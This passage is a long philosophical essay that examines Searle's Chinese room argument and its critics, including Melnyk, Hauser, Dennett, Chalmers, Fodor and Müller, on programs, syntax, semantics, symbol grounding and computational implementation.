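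But he thinks another account is just as plausible. It keeps the pairing between abstract and physical states, and adds that some physical states must have particular causal connections to the outside world. For example, the state paired with input I1 might have to occur in response to red objects, and the state paired with I2 in response to round ones. A machine whose states follow the right pattern without these connections would not be running the program. Machines built from different materials could still run it, because a camera and an eye can both respond to red objects. But programming a machine would now mean relating its symbols to things in the world as well as to each other. The Russian example gives no reason to doubt that this could produce meaning, because the student learned only how the words relate to other words.

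Searle's answer to the robot reply also depends on what counts as running a program. According to that reply, a computer would understand Chinese if engineers built it into a robot that could perceive and act. Searle answered in 1980 that the reply concedes his point, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. If those relations are part of what it is to run the program, the reply does not concede his point, and his answer fails.

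Searle gives a second answer in *Can Computers Think?* He imagines shuffling symbols inside the robot's skull. When the robot picks up a hamburger, the symbol for hamburger comes into the room, but he has no way of knowing what it means. Melnyk observes that Axiom 3 does not support this answer, because it concerns only the relations among symbols. Searle would need a stronger axiom stating that relations between symbols and other things are also not enough for meaning, and neither the Russian example nor the logician's formulas support that.

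Melnyk argues that his alternative is not a redefinition invented to save strong AI. People ordinarily think of a program, he says, as a set of simple rules that will accomplish some task if a machine follows them, and both his account and Searle's fit this idea. He also denies that Searle can appeal to Alan Turing. The machines in Turing's 1936 paper compute numbers, so the marks they print must be able to stand for numbers. In the 1950 paper, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, so it has to take in and produce English sentences. Melnyk argues that neither paper says a matching pattern of states is enough to run a program. He concludes that Searle's argument depends on an undefended "definitional assumption". He does not need to show that his own account is better, because Searle's conclusion is supposed to hold for every kind of program.

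In Searle's defence, he did not invent the account he uses, which Melnyk himself found in a textbook by John Haugeland. Paul Schweizer calls a similar account the natural standard because it adds no substantive assumptions to the mathematical theory of computation. Melnyk's alternative also has odd consequences. If a technician unplugged a robot's camera and fed the computer a recording that put it through exactly the same states as before, the computer might, on this alternative, no longer be running its program. Most programmers would say that it was running the same program on recorded data.

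So it seems unfair to say that Searle rigged the definition of "program". A better criticism is that his definition of strong AI is unclear. He defines it as the thesis that anything with the right program and "the right inputs and outputs" would have a mind. If the right inputs are just the right symbols, the causes of those symbols don't matter. If they are symbols with the right causes, strong AI already includes the connections to the world that Melnyk wants, and nobody has to redefine "program". Searle's answers to the robot reply suggest that he means only the symbols, but his opponents could reasonably have meant more.

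### Who held strong AI

Hauser makes a related complaint about the name "strong AI", which he thinks covers three different theses in Searle's writing:

- Actual AI: some computers already think.
- Possible AI: computers can think, or someday will.
- Essential AI: thinking is the right kind of computing, so anything that computes in the right way must be thinking.

Conclusion 1, that programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds, contradicts only Essential AI. Computers might think even if thinking does not consist in running a program, because one thing can reliably cause another without logically guaranteeing it, as beheading causes death in Hauser's example. The argument does not refute all of Essential AI, which on Hauser's definition includes the claim that everything that thinks is computing. That claim could be true even if computing were not sufficient for thinking.

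Hauser compares Searle's procedure to a bait and switch, because Searle refutes only Essential AI but seems to have refuted Actual AI too. Searle contrasts strong AI with weak AI, on which computers only simulate thinking. A reader may assume that one of the two must be true, and so take the refutation of strong AI to show that computers only simulate thinking, which is the denial of Actual AI. A reviewer of Hauser's paper protested that Searle explicitly allows for thinking machines, and Searle does say that he has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. Hauser answered that Searle also wrote that a computer running one of Schank's story programs understands "exactly nothing".

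This last remark goes beyond Conclusion 1. To show that Schank's computer understood nothing, Searle would also need to show that its hardware did not produce understanding in some other way. That is a claim about a particular machine, and it does not follow from the axioms. Few people would doubt it about a computer of the 1970s, though Hauser might, since he believes that even pocket calculators have some mental properties.

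The same distinctions help to show whether Searle had real opponents. *Can Computers Think?* lists claims that he finds preposterous. By his account, Herbert Simon said that existing machines can literally think, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that even thermostats have beliefs. When Searle asked which beliefs, McCarthy answered that his thermostat had three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold and that it is just right. Simon's and McCarthy's claims, as Searle reports them, belong to Actual AI. Marvin Minsky's remark that we will be lucky if the next generation of computers keeps us as household pets is a prediction, so it belongs to Possible AI.

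Only two of the people on Searle's list clearly held the thesis that his argument contradicts. Searle reports that Allen Newell claimed to have discovered that intelligence is just the manipulation of physical symbols, with no essential connection to any kind of hardware. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that consciousness consists of formal processes, which could go on in materials better suited than our bodies to a cooling universe. So Searle did not invent his target, but he made it look more popular than his examples show. Newell's version fits Axiom 1 badly. In 1980 Searle quoted Newell as holding that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system, and Hauser stresses the word "operation" because a program on a shelf does not operate.

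### Causal powers equal to the brain's

Searle's critics find another ambiguity in his remarks about causal powers. From the premise that brains cause minds, he infers that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. Computers plainly lack many of the powers of brains, so a reader may conclude that they cannot cause minds. Hauser argues that this conclusion depends on using "equal" in two senses. If Searle means an equal power to cause minds, his inference is trivially correct, but assuming that computers lack this power begs the question. If he means powers that are equal in every respect, it is far from obvious that computers would need them to cause minds. Dynamite, for example, can kill people just as an atomic bomb can, though it is much less powerful.

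Searle meant the trivial claim. In *Can Computers Think?* he calls it "a trivial consequence" of his premise and illustrates it with engines. If a petrol engine drives his car at seventy-five miles an hour, any diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power. He also says that if Martians with only green slime in their heads have mental states, the slime must have powers equal to a human brain's. When Kenneth MacQueen accused him in 1990 of confusing what is sufficient for a mind with what is necessary for one, Searle denied it and, Hauser reports, chose the trivial reading. So he did not commit the fallacy, but on this reading his claim gives no reason to doubt that computers have the required powers.

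Engineers can measure an engine's power on a test bench before anyone puts it in a car, but nobody has a similar measure of the power to cause minds. If neuroscientists had one, they might find that computers have too little of this power. Hauser argues, though, that even discovering how brains cause minds would not settle the question. A petrol engine's power depends on its displacement and compression ratio, but an electric motor produces horsepower with neither. So even if brains produce thoughts by chemical means, computers might produce them by electrical ones.

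Dennett has a different worry, about how anyone could find out which things have the powers needed to produce a mind. Searle concedes that engineers might build a silicon device that reproduces everything a brain does to control behaviour, at the same speed, but he holds that this would not show that the device had a mind. He told Dennett that control powers by themselves are "irrelevant". In that case, Dennett suggests, perhaps the brains of left-handed people only mimic the brains that produce real thoughts. Asking left-handers would not help, because they would say they have minds either way. Searle calls it an empirical question whether silicon can produce a mind, but it is hard to see what evidence he would accept from anyone else's case. This is a problem for his positive view about brains, but not for Conclusion 1.

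### Causal structure without a particular hardware

Several of these criticisms depend on the fact that a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. Searle has a reply that applies to all of them, which he used against the Churchlands. He argued that strong AI is the view that the hardware is irrelevant, so a critic who appeals to physical causes has abandoned strong AI. The reply is fair to opponents who told him that a mind could run on anything.

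It does seem to apply to Dennett. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower because it is built from beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast machine can guide a body through the world, and Dennett is prepared to say that only the fast one literally has a mind. He thinks it possible that only organic tissue could run the right program quickly enough, in which case the brain's chemistry would be indispensable, but only because of its speed.

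Hauser points out that if thinking requires a certain speed, believers in strong AI lose a popular argument. The argument is that thinking is a kind of computing, that a universal Turing machine can compute anything computable, and that digital computers are universal Turing machines apart from their practical limits, so digital computers can think. But Turing's result doesn't cover speed, so it leaves open whether any digital computer could compute fast enough to count as thinking.

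Searle defines strong AI as a thesis about any physical system, even one made of beer cans, so by his definition Dennett has abandoned it. Dennett says that his version is all that strong AI is committed to, and that most of its supporters would approve of it. If both men stopped using the name, Dennett would still hold that a fast enough computer with the right program literally has a mind, and Searle would still reply that such a machine might be a "total zombie", which behaves as we do but has no conscious mental life. Defining "strong AI" differently would not settle their disagreement about what it takes to have a mind.

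A defender of strong AI can still answer that what matters is how the causes are organised, not the material. Chalmers develops this answer in detail in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012), which defines what it is for a physical system to implement a computation. In the simplest case, a computation is a set of rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that state S with input I leads to state S′ and output O′. A system implements the computation if its physical states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to the formal ones so that, for every rule, being in any state that maps to S and receiving any input that maps to I reliably causes the system to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O′. For more complicated computations, each state is a list of components, and each component normally has to correspond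 to a separate region of the system.

This is close to the account of programs that Melnyk says Searle assumes, but Chalmers emphasises a different part of it. The definition requires physical states to cause one another, so a computation specifies abstractly how a system's causes are organised. In *The Conscious Mind* he describes an ordinary computer that simulates someone's brain neuron by neuron, so that voltages in its circuits affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. Chalmers thinks this pattern is responsible for conscious experience in both the brain and the computer.

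Chalmers accepts that the right pattern of causes is not enough for everything. Digestion implements some computation, as every physical process does, but his workstation could implement the same computation without digesting anything. To show that minds are different, he imagines replacing the parts of a conscious system one at a time, with each new part keeping the causal role of the old one. If the final system were not conscious, experience would have to fade somewhere along the way even though the system's organisation never changed, which he finds implausible. This argument gives a reason to treat minds differently from cakes and digestion, which the recipe parody did not. But it relies on a judgment about an imagined case, and Searle could reply that experience might fade in just this way.

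Chalmers says he is defending what Searle calls strong AI, but he accepts less than Searle's definition requires. He holds that the right computation produces consciousness by a law of nature. He allows that the same computation could logically have occurred without consciousness, and adds that the same is true of the processes in a brain. As with Shaffer's imagined law of nature, Conclusion 1 could be true even if every computer that runs the right program is conscious, whatever it is made of.

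A critic of Chalmers has to argue instead that computers have the wrong kind of causal structure. In *The causal topography of cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Searle makes a similar point in *Can Computers Think?*, where he remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us all wet. A storm makes people wet because it contains water, and a simulation with the same pattern of causes contains none. Whether minds depend on their material as storms do is a question about minds, so defining "program" cannot answer it.

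## The case that Searle gives a real argument

Searle weakened his case by calling Axiom 3 true by definition, but his argument may be better than that description suggests. The best case for him begins with how much proponents of strong AI claim. It then relies on a reason he gave for Axiom 3 in 1990, which doesn't depend on his view of what happens in the Chinese room.

### One possible case is enough

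Searle defines strong AI as the constitutive claim that running the right program is all there is to thinking. One can refute a claim of this kind by describing a possible counterexample, even if it has never occurred. Suppose someone says that being legal tender is just a matter of having a certain printed pattern. A forger could copy the pattern perfectly, but his notes would not be legal tender, so being legal tender must involve something more, such as who issued the note.

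The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Chinese room argument uses Searle himself as the counterexample, since he could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand the language. Believers in strong AI need only one program that works, so Searle's claim must hold for every candidate. Showing that Schank's story programs fail would not be enough. The need to cover every program may be why Searle says so little about what is in the rule book.

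Herbert Simon was one of Searle's original targets. In 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and a co-author, Eisenstadt, granted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program able to pass for a human in conversation necessarily understands. They defended only "empirical strong AI", the thesis that someone can program a computer to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding. Simon may never have cared much about the logical thesis, but Searle's argument has some content if it led an opponent to give that thesis up.

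The forger works as a counterexample because everyone agrees that his notes are not legal tender. Searle also needs a case that both sides would describe in the same way, but defenders of the systems reply do not agree that the room contains the program without the understanding.

### Chinese, chess and the stock market

Searle tries to give a real argument in his reply to the Churchlands. He supposes that some undetectable Chinese thinking really is going on in the room, and asks what makes the symbol manipulation into Chinese thoughts in particular. One might answer that Chinese speakers wrote the program to process information in Chinese, and Searle doesn't dispute this. He then imagines that the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window finds that she can read them as stock market predictions. The man is still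 shuffling symbols exactly as before. "Which semantics is the system giving off now?" Searle asks. He thinks nothing could make one answer right, and concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

A variation makes the argument somewhat stronger. Two rooms have identical rule books. Chinese speakers wrote one to hold conversations, and by an extraordinary coincidence some chess players wrote the other to play chess in a private notation. If manipulating the symbols were enough to fix their meaning, they would mean the same in both rooms. A believer in strong AI could say that the chess players had built a Chinese thinker without knowing it, but she would then have to explain why it thinks in Chinese and not about chess. She can see this difficulty without first deciding that programs cannot think, so Searle has given her a reason for Axiom 3 that does not beg the question.

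Searle's reason is weaker than he claims. He promises that anyone who denies the axiom will run into inconsistencies, but he doesn't produce one. The symbols might have both meanings at once, as he mentions himself, and that would be odd but not contradictory. He also overstates the importance of the fact that people can interpret the symbols in different ways. If two spies agree to treat the words of a weather forecast as chess moves, the forecaster still means what she says about the rain. Searle needs to show that nothing in how the symbols are manipulated favours one interpretation over another.

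One can check this directly with a very small computer. An electronic gate has two input wires and one output wire, and each wire carries either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. Which function the gate computes depends on which voltage stands for 1:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
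| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high is 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the function AND. If high is 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is OR. An engineer could measure every voltage in the gate and still not know which of these functions it computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, argue that, except in special cases, a physical system's behavior does not determine what function it computes. They warn neuroscientists to be careful about saying that some part of the brain computes a particular function.

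So the gate's form leaves open which function it computes. Even if everyone agrees that it computes AND, its 1s could stand for turned keys or for true sentences.

Not every reading fits the gate. Suppose each of its three wires may have its own code, provided that the code never changes. There are then eight ways to assign 1s and 0s to the wires, and they yield eight different functions. No assignment yields the other eight of the sixteen possible functions from two inputs to one output. One of these is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and therefore in two of the four rows of its truth table. The gate's output is high in one row and low in three, so relabelling the wires cannot make it 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two.

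Complicated systems are usually harder to reinterpret than simple ones. A five-letter word in a simple substitution cipher might be any of thousands of English words, but a whole page in the same cipher normally has only one sensible solution. Searle says there is no limit to the interpretations one can give the symbols in the room. But for the chess reading to work, every answer the rule book could produce, after any series of questions, would have to stand for a legal move at that point in the game. He gives no reason to think that a rule book good enough to pass for a native speaker would also meet this condition. One could force a fit by making a list that pairs each entire conversation with a game of chess, but then the fit would come entirely from the list.

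But Searle needs less than he claims. Two conflicting readings are enough to show that manipulating symbols does not determine their meaning, and any circuit made of such gates has a second reading, in which every 1 is read as a 0 and every 0 as a 1. The second reading usually gives a different function, although a three-input gate whose output always agrees with the majority of its inputs computes the same function on both readings. The example cannot show, however, that two readings of a complex program would ever differ as much as a conversation differs from a game of chess.

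A defender of strong AI might therefore say that the right program must be so rich that essentially only one reading fits it. Searle could reply that a program can fit a reading without meaning it. Marks that waves happened to leave on a beach would not be a message, even if they had exactly one sensible decoding. This reply seems fair, but the analogy is limited because a program can answer questions and marks on a beach cannot.

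### Connections to the world

Suppose a bank installs the gate in a vault that opens with two keys. Turning a key makes one of the inputs high, and a high output slides back the bolt. The gate itself hasn't changed, but the wiring around it makes it hard to maintain that a high input could equally well stand for an unturned key. Defenders of the robot reply think cameras and limbs could limit what the symbols in a computer stand for in the same way.

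When Searle published his argument, many philosophers were coming to think that meaning depends on connections of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat, connected only to a computer that generates a virtual world, could not even wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. Its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to real brains or vats because they would have no connection with them.

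On a causal theory of content, an internal state means *kiwi* if kiwis cause it in the right way. The difficulty is saying what the right way is. If a chicken in poor light sometimes causes the same state, one could say that the state means *kiwi or chicken in poor light*, and then the system would never make a mistake. Teleological theorists answer that what a state means depends on what it is for. If natural selection or learning preserved the state because it kept track of kiwis, then responding to a chicken is an error. Fred Dretske developed an account that depends on history in this way. He agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, because people do the adding with them. He also held that if lightning struck a swamp and created a perfect copy of a living person, the copy would have no beliefs, since it would have no history. On this view the states of most machines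 lack the history they would need to have meaning, though a machine that learned could apparently acquire it.

If any theory of this kind is right, Axiom 3 is true. Two systems could follow the same rules for the same symbols and mean different things by them because their surroundings or pasts differed. But a computer with the right connections could still mean something. Tim Crane took a similar position in 1991. He thought that Searle begged the question by denying that thinking is formal symbol manipulation, but that Searle was nevertheless correct. Crane suggested that if the outside world had some effect on the room, meaning might begin to emerge. Jerry Fodor, who helped to create the computational theory of mind, had already granted in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough by itself to have that brain's beliefs. Evidently, committed computationalists could accept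 Searle's conclusion about programs without giving up much of their theory.

Searle gives much the same reply as when he imagined himself inside the robot's skull. He says that sensors supply only more symbols. If a ticker tape in the room printed digits from a video camera, the man would just look them up in a larger rule book.

Fodor objected that this shows only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world, not that every link would fail. The man's ignorance may not matter either, because on a causal theory a state can mean something even if nobody inside the system knows what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a state to a photograph of Alan Turing, which is still of Turing even if the person looking at it takes him for somebody else.

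Fodor did not know what the right link was, and by 1991 he had moved away from this reply. He proposed to define running a program so that each symbol must directly cause the next step, with no person in between. On that definition the man in the room is not running the program, so the story is irrelevant. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. He had some reason to complain, because Fodor was trying to dismiss his example by redefining a term.

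Searle also had a deeper disagreement with causal theorists. He continued to think of meaning as subjective, and appears to have held that genuinely mental states must be at least potentially conscious. A photograph can be about Turing without being about anything for the photograph itself. If meaning requires consciousness, a camera alone will not supply meaning. But this is a further thesis about meaning, which Axiom 3 does not contain and the chess example does not support.

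The chess example may prove too much, because it could apply to brains as well. If someone can treat the symbols in the room as moves in a game of chess, she can treat the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that Searle's argument could be turned against brains, since brains work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that have no meaning in themselves. Searle has to say that something besides the pattern of firing settles what the speaker means. He thinks it is the brain's biology, while a causal theorist thinks it is the speaker's dealings with the world. Reinterpreting the symbols does not show which of them is right.

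The chess example is most damaging to theories that place meaning entirely inside the system. On these theories, a state represents a kiwi because of its links to other states, such as those for *bird* and *flightless*. The same small network would fit *whale*, *mammal* and *legless* equally well. A larger network would rule out many such substitutions, just as a longer coded message rules out more possible decodings, but nobody has shown that adding links would eventually leave only one interpretation.

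### The symbol grounding problem

Stevan Harnad turned Searle's argument into the question of how a system's symbols can acquire meaning if the part that manipulates them is merely syntactic. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and robots with cameras are one attempt to solve it.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argued that computationalism cannot explain how grounding happens. If the mind is a digital computer, it computes over symbols that are either meaningful or meaningless. If they are meaningful, the system had meaningful symbols from the start. If they are meaningless, the system has no thoughts about anything until it has grounded its symbols. Müller holds that grounding itself requires such thoughts, so it could never begin. He concludes that a computationalist has to accept innate meanings either way.

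This depends on whether a system needs thoughts about something to ground a symbol. A causal theorist would say it doesn't. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, although nothing in the tree is trying to keep a record. Learning or natural selection might build meanings from links like this without relying on any existing meanings. Searle would dispute that information of this sort ever amounts to meaning.

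Six years later, in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) reconsidered what the problem is. He agrees with Searle's critics that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man does not, but he thinks the room shows that someone has to explain how it could. He describes a standoff in which philosophers tell AI researchers that they cannot succeed until they solve the problem, and the researchers reply that they are doing fine without a solution.

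Müller then examines two proposed solutions. Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo required that a system start with no innate meanings and receive none from outside, though it could have abilities of its own. They proposed that its symbols could get their first meanings from the actions it performs, giving as one example a simple device that follows walls. Müller answers that if the device has no goals, nothing it does is a success or a failure, so it cannot use a symbol rightly or wrongly, and it has no more meaning than a sunflower turning towards the light. If it does have goals, he argues, they must be innate or come from its designers, which he thinks breaks Floridi and Taddeo's rules.

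Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem was solved. His robots, which had bodies and sensors, developed networks of objects, symbols and concepts by interacting with one another. Müller objects that the programmers decided what would count as successful communication and chose the settings that achieved it. He adds, in the spirit of Searle, that a model of lactation does not produce milk.

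Müller suggests dividing the problem of meaning as Chalmers divided the problem of consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning does, including the behaviour it makes possible. The hard problem is how anything physical gives rise to meaning. Müller thinks this involves consciousness, because the experience of understanding is part of what we call understanding. In his view, Steels's robots may help with the easy problem, which is the only one he considers urgent, but they do not address the hard one.

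The chess example gives a good reason to think that rules for symbols are not enough even for the easy problem, since something has to connect the symbols to kiwis or to chess. But a camera and a suitable history might be enough to make that connection. Searle wanted more than the connection, as did Harnad, who later argued that a robot might have symbols grounded in the world and still lack the feeling of understanding. If that feeling is part of what "semantics" means, then a causal theory cannot account for semantics, but the reinterpretation argument did not establish this.

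### Rocks and walls that run programs

In his original argument, Searle assumed that computers at least have syntax. He withdrew that assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He argued that a computer contains no 0s and 1s, only things that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle cites Ned Block, who described a gate that uses 4 volts and 7 volts as its two digits, and another that works with cats, mice and cheese. People can also make a carburettor from various materials, but only from ones that produce the right physical effects. Computers are different, Searle says, because people define them by assigning 0s and 1s, and they can assign those to anything.

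He concludes that syntax exists only for an observer who treats something as symbols, and is not a physical feature like mass. An object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it would function as a chair only for people who used it as one. He also argues that, under what he calls the standard textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

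If every sufficiently complex object, even a wall, ran every program, Searle would hardly need the Chinese room. The man would already be running a program for Chinese before he went in, and so would everyone else who speaks no Chinese. A believer in strong AI would have to give up that view or accept that walls have minds.

Putnam had published a more detailed argument for a similar claim in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how it works. A finite-state automaton is a finite list of states with rules for which state follows which. Take one that alternates between two states, A and B, and take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its condition during the first minute s1, during the second s2, and so on to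 s7. Now define two new states:

- a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7
- b = s2 or s4 or s6

Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Since one can group the minutes however one likes, the same method matches the rock to any other automaton of this kind.

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only what the automaton did on one occasion. An automaton's rules also determine what it would have done in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither a nor b. And if the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to it, because C never occurred. His definition of implementation requires a system to follow every rule reliably, including those that never happen to apply.

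Chalmers shows that this is not enough to exclude the rock. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it, such as a mark on the surface. While the dial is at 1, successive states of the clock can stand for the states that the automaton goes through. If the automaton has a state that never comes up, the clock's first state with the dial at 2 can stand for it, and the mapping can continue from there until every rule corresponds to something that the rock would reliably do.

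Chalmers responds that automata without inputs are far too simple to describe a mind, because they can only run through a fixed sequence of states. If an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on both its current state and the input, and an ordinary rock cannot meet this condition. Some strange results still remain. Suppose a program works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. A much simpler machine that always outputs 0 would also count as running this program if it had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

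He therefore prefers automata whose states have many separate parts. Faking one of these in Putnam's way would require every part to keep a record of the previous state of every other part. With only three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start, which is more than any wall can hold. And no one supposes that the molecules in Searle's wall would have moved as WordStar requires if a typist had pressed a different key.

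Such gigantic systems are logically possible. Chalmers thinks they shouldn't count as running the program, but he admits he has no exact condition to exclude them. This matters more for strong AI as Searle defines it than for Chalmers's own view, on which the right program produces a mind by a law of nature. Strong AI holds that thinking consists in running the right program, which implies that anything that could possibly run it would think, whatever its size.

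In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) rejects the appeal to what a system would have done. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running its program. Chalmers can accept this, because he distinguishes an automaton from the trace it leaves on one run. But Chalmers also mentions a worry from Tim Maudlin that looks like a more serious problem for strong AI than Searle's example of a wall that runs WordStar. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that is currently inactive. This changes nothing that is actually happening, so it is hard to believe that it could change the system's conscious experience. But it does change what the system would have done, so by Chalmers's definition the system may no longer be running the same program.

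### Whether the later argument undercuts Axiom 1

Searle expected a reply like Chalmers's. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that a wall runs WordStar, perhaps by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states. But he insisted that this would not solve the problem, because even then a physical state would be a computational state only if somebody assigned it that role.

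The gate in the vault shows that this is partly true. Someone has to decide whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0, but the output is high only when both inputs are high, whatever anyone decides. Chalmers accepts that computation depends on an observer in a weak sense, because most systems implement several automata and people can choose which one to talk about. By his definition, it is an objective fact that the gate implements both AND and OR. Searle accepts that we could no doubt discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a text editor running on his computer. He denies only that the brain would then be computing, since nobody would be using the pattern to compute.

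A defender of strong AI could accept Searle's use of the word "computing" and claim instead that anything with the right pattern of causes has a mind. She and Searle would then agree that whether something has that pattern does not depend on an observer. Georges Rey makes a related objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Searle points out that physics does not define symbols or syntax, but physics does not define kidneys either, so this does not show that symbols and syntax depend on an observer.

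Searle's later view changes the position of Axiom 1, the premise that programs are formal. He says in the address that he was wrong to assume that describing a computer in terms of syntax was unproblematic. The axiom is still true of a program considered as a set of rules. The two arguments are also consistent, since Searle can say that a computer would not have semantics even if it had syntax, and then add that it does not really have syntax.

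However, he needs Axiom 1 to apply to running computers, and his later view that a computer has no syntax of its own makes this harder. On this view, a computer is an electronic device whose states cause one another, and Axiom 3 places no limit on what electronic devices can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with a kitchen toaster. If a light square of bread stands for 0 and a dark one for 1, a toaster rewrites 0s as 1s, but nobody asks how that syntax produces toast. Similarly, the designers of a computer that understands Chinese would have to get meaning from causes, not from syntax. Searle would answer, as he did to the Churchlands, that strong AI's defenders have ruled out any appeal to the hardware.

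Searle also gains a new argument that needs neither Axiom 3 nor the Chinese room. Whether something has a mind does not depend on an observer. If whether it runs a program does, then having a mind cannot consist in running a program. The conclusion follows, but the second premise depends on what counts as running a program, and it is false by Chalmers's definition. This argument is therefore more open to the charge of winning by definition than the one about Chinese and chess.

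The greatest threat to Axiom 1 comes from people who agree with Searle that the physics of a gate does not settle what it computes, but look for something else that does. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf compare several proposals. Some philosophers appeal to physical properties of the system or its immediate surroundings. Others say that what a system computes depends on what its states represent. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf prefer to appeal, where necessary, to what the system is for in its wider environment. For example, one might say that the gate computes AND because its job is to keep the vault shut until someone has turned both keys. If what a machine computes depends on what its states represent, then running a particular program already involves meaning, and Axiom 1 is false of running programs.

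## Whether the Chinese room is evidence in its own right

Searle may not need Axiom 3. If the man in the room runs a program for Chinese and nothing in the room understands Chinese, then running the program is not enough for understanding, however anyone defines "syntax" or "semantics". But critics dispute the premise that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and Searle would have to answer them without relying on the axiom.

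### The argument without Axiom 3

Hauser writes this shorter argument in his notation for the axioms. P is best read here as "is a running Program", because the man in the room is running one.

- Axiom 2. ∀x (Mx → Sx): every mind has semantics.
- Result of the experiment. ¬∀x (Px → Sx): not every running Program has semantics.
- Conclusion 1. ¬∀x (Px → Mx): not every running Program is a mind.

The argument is valid. If the experiment has the result Searle claims, at least one running Program lacks semantics. By Axiom 2, minds have semantics, so that running Program is not a mind. Hauser objected that in the simplest version of the longer argument, the formal thing without semantics might be a logician's uninterpreted calculus and not a Program. This objection doesn't apply here, because the man is running a Program.

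The short argument does not use Axiom 1 either. It has no premise that a running program is purely formal, so the objections about programs on shelves and recipes for cakes do not apply to it. Hauser finds it odd that Searle preferred a longer argument that looks invalid.

Hauser credits Gregory Sheridan with a "bare bones" version of the argument that leaves out semantics. It says only that Searle runs the program without understanding Chinese, so running it is not sufficient for understanding. Hauser sees two advantages for Searle in mentioning semantics. First, because all thoughts and beliefs have contents, the conclusion covers more than understanding. Second, Searle can say, as he did in 1988, that he is not relying on an intuition about his own understanding.

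But mentioning semantics makes the result harder to establish. The man doesn't know what the symbols mean, but it doesn't follow that they mean nothing. In Hauser's example, nobody doubts that the "cherry" entries in a cherry farmer's spreadsheet refer to cherries. Searle would answer that the entries get their meaning from the farmer. He may be right, but the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show it. The bare-bones version avoids this problem, so it is a better test of what the room can establish by itself.

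### How the room and the axiom support each other

Searle does not keep this argument separate from the longer one. As Hauser points out, Searle uses the room to support the axiom and the axiom to defend his description of the room.

In his 1990 article, Searle credits the room with demonstrating Axiom 3, then says on the same page that "we know independently" that manipulating symbols cannot guarantee meaning. He calls this the principle on which the Chinese room argument works. In his address of the same year, he describes himself running a program for Chinese without understanding a word, and immediately adds that the argument rests on a logical truth. He describes this truth in almost the same words in his 1992 book.

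Two claims can legitimately support each other if each also has support of its own. Two witnesses who saw the same accident make each other more believable, but if each person believes in the accident only because the other reported it, their agreement is no evidence that it happened. By "independently", Searle may mean that he has other grounds for the axiom, such as the argument about Chinese and chess. He could use those grounds to defend what he says about the room, but then the room would only illustrate a point he had already established.

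The 1990 article lists seven common objections, including that the man understands Chinese without knowing it, that an unconscious subsystem in him understands it, and that the whole room does. Searle says all seven fail because they do not deal with the distinction between formal symbol manipulation and mental contents. He is again relying on the axiom, which anyone who raises these objections is likely to doubt.

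### The man and the system

On the systems reply, the man is like a computer's central processing unit, and it is the whole system, including the rule book, the baskets of symbols and any scratch paper, that understands Chinese. Searle once asked a proponent whether he meant that the room understands Chinese, and he said yes. Searle calls this a daring move, but says it is implausible and fails "on purely logical grounds". He argues that shuffling symbols gives the room no more access to their meanings than it gives the man, but this, as in 1984, just applies Axiom 3 to a larger object.

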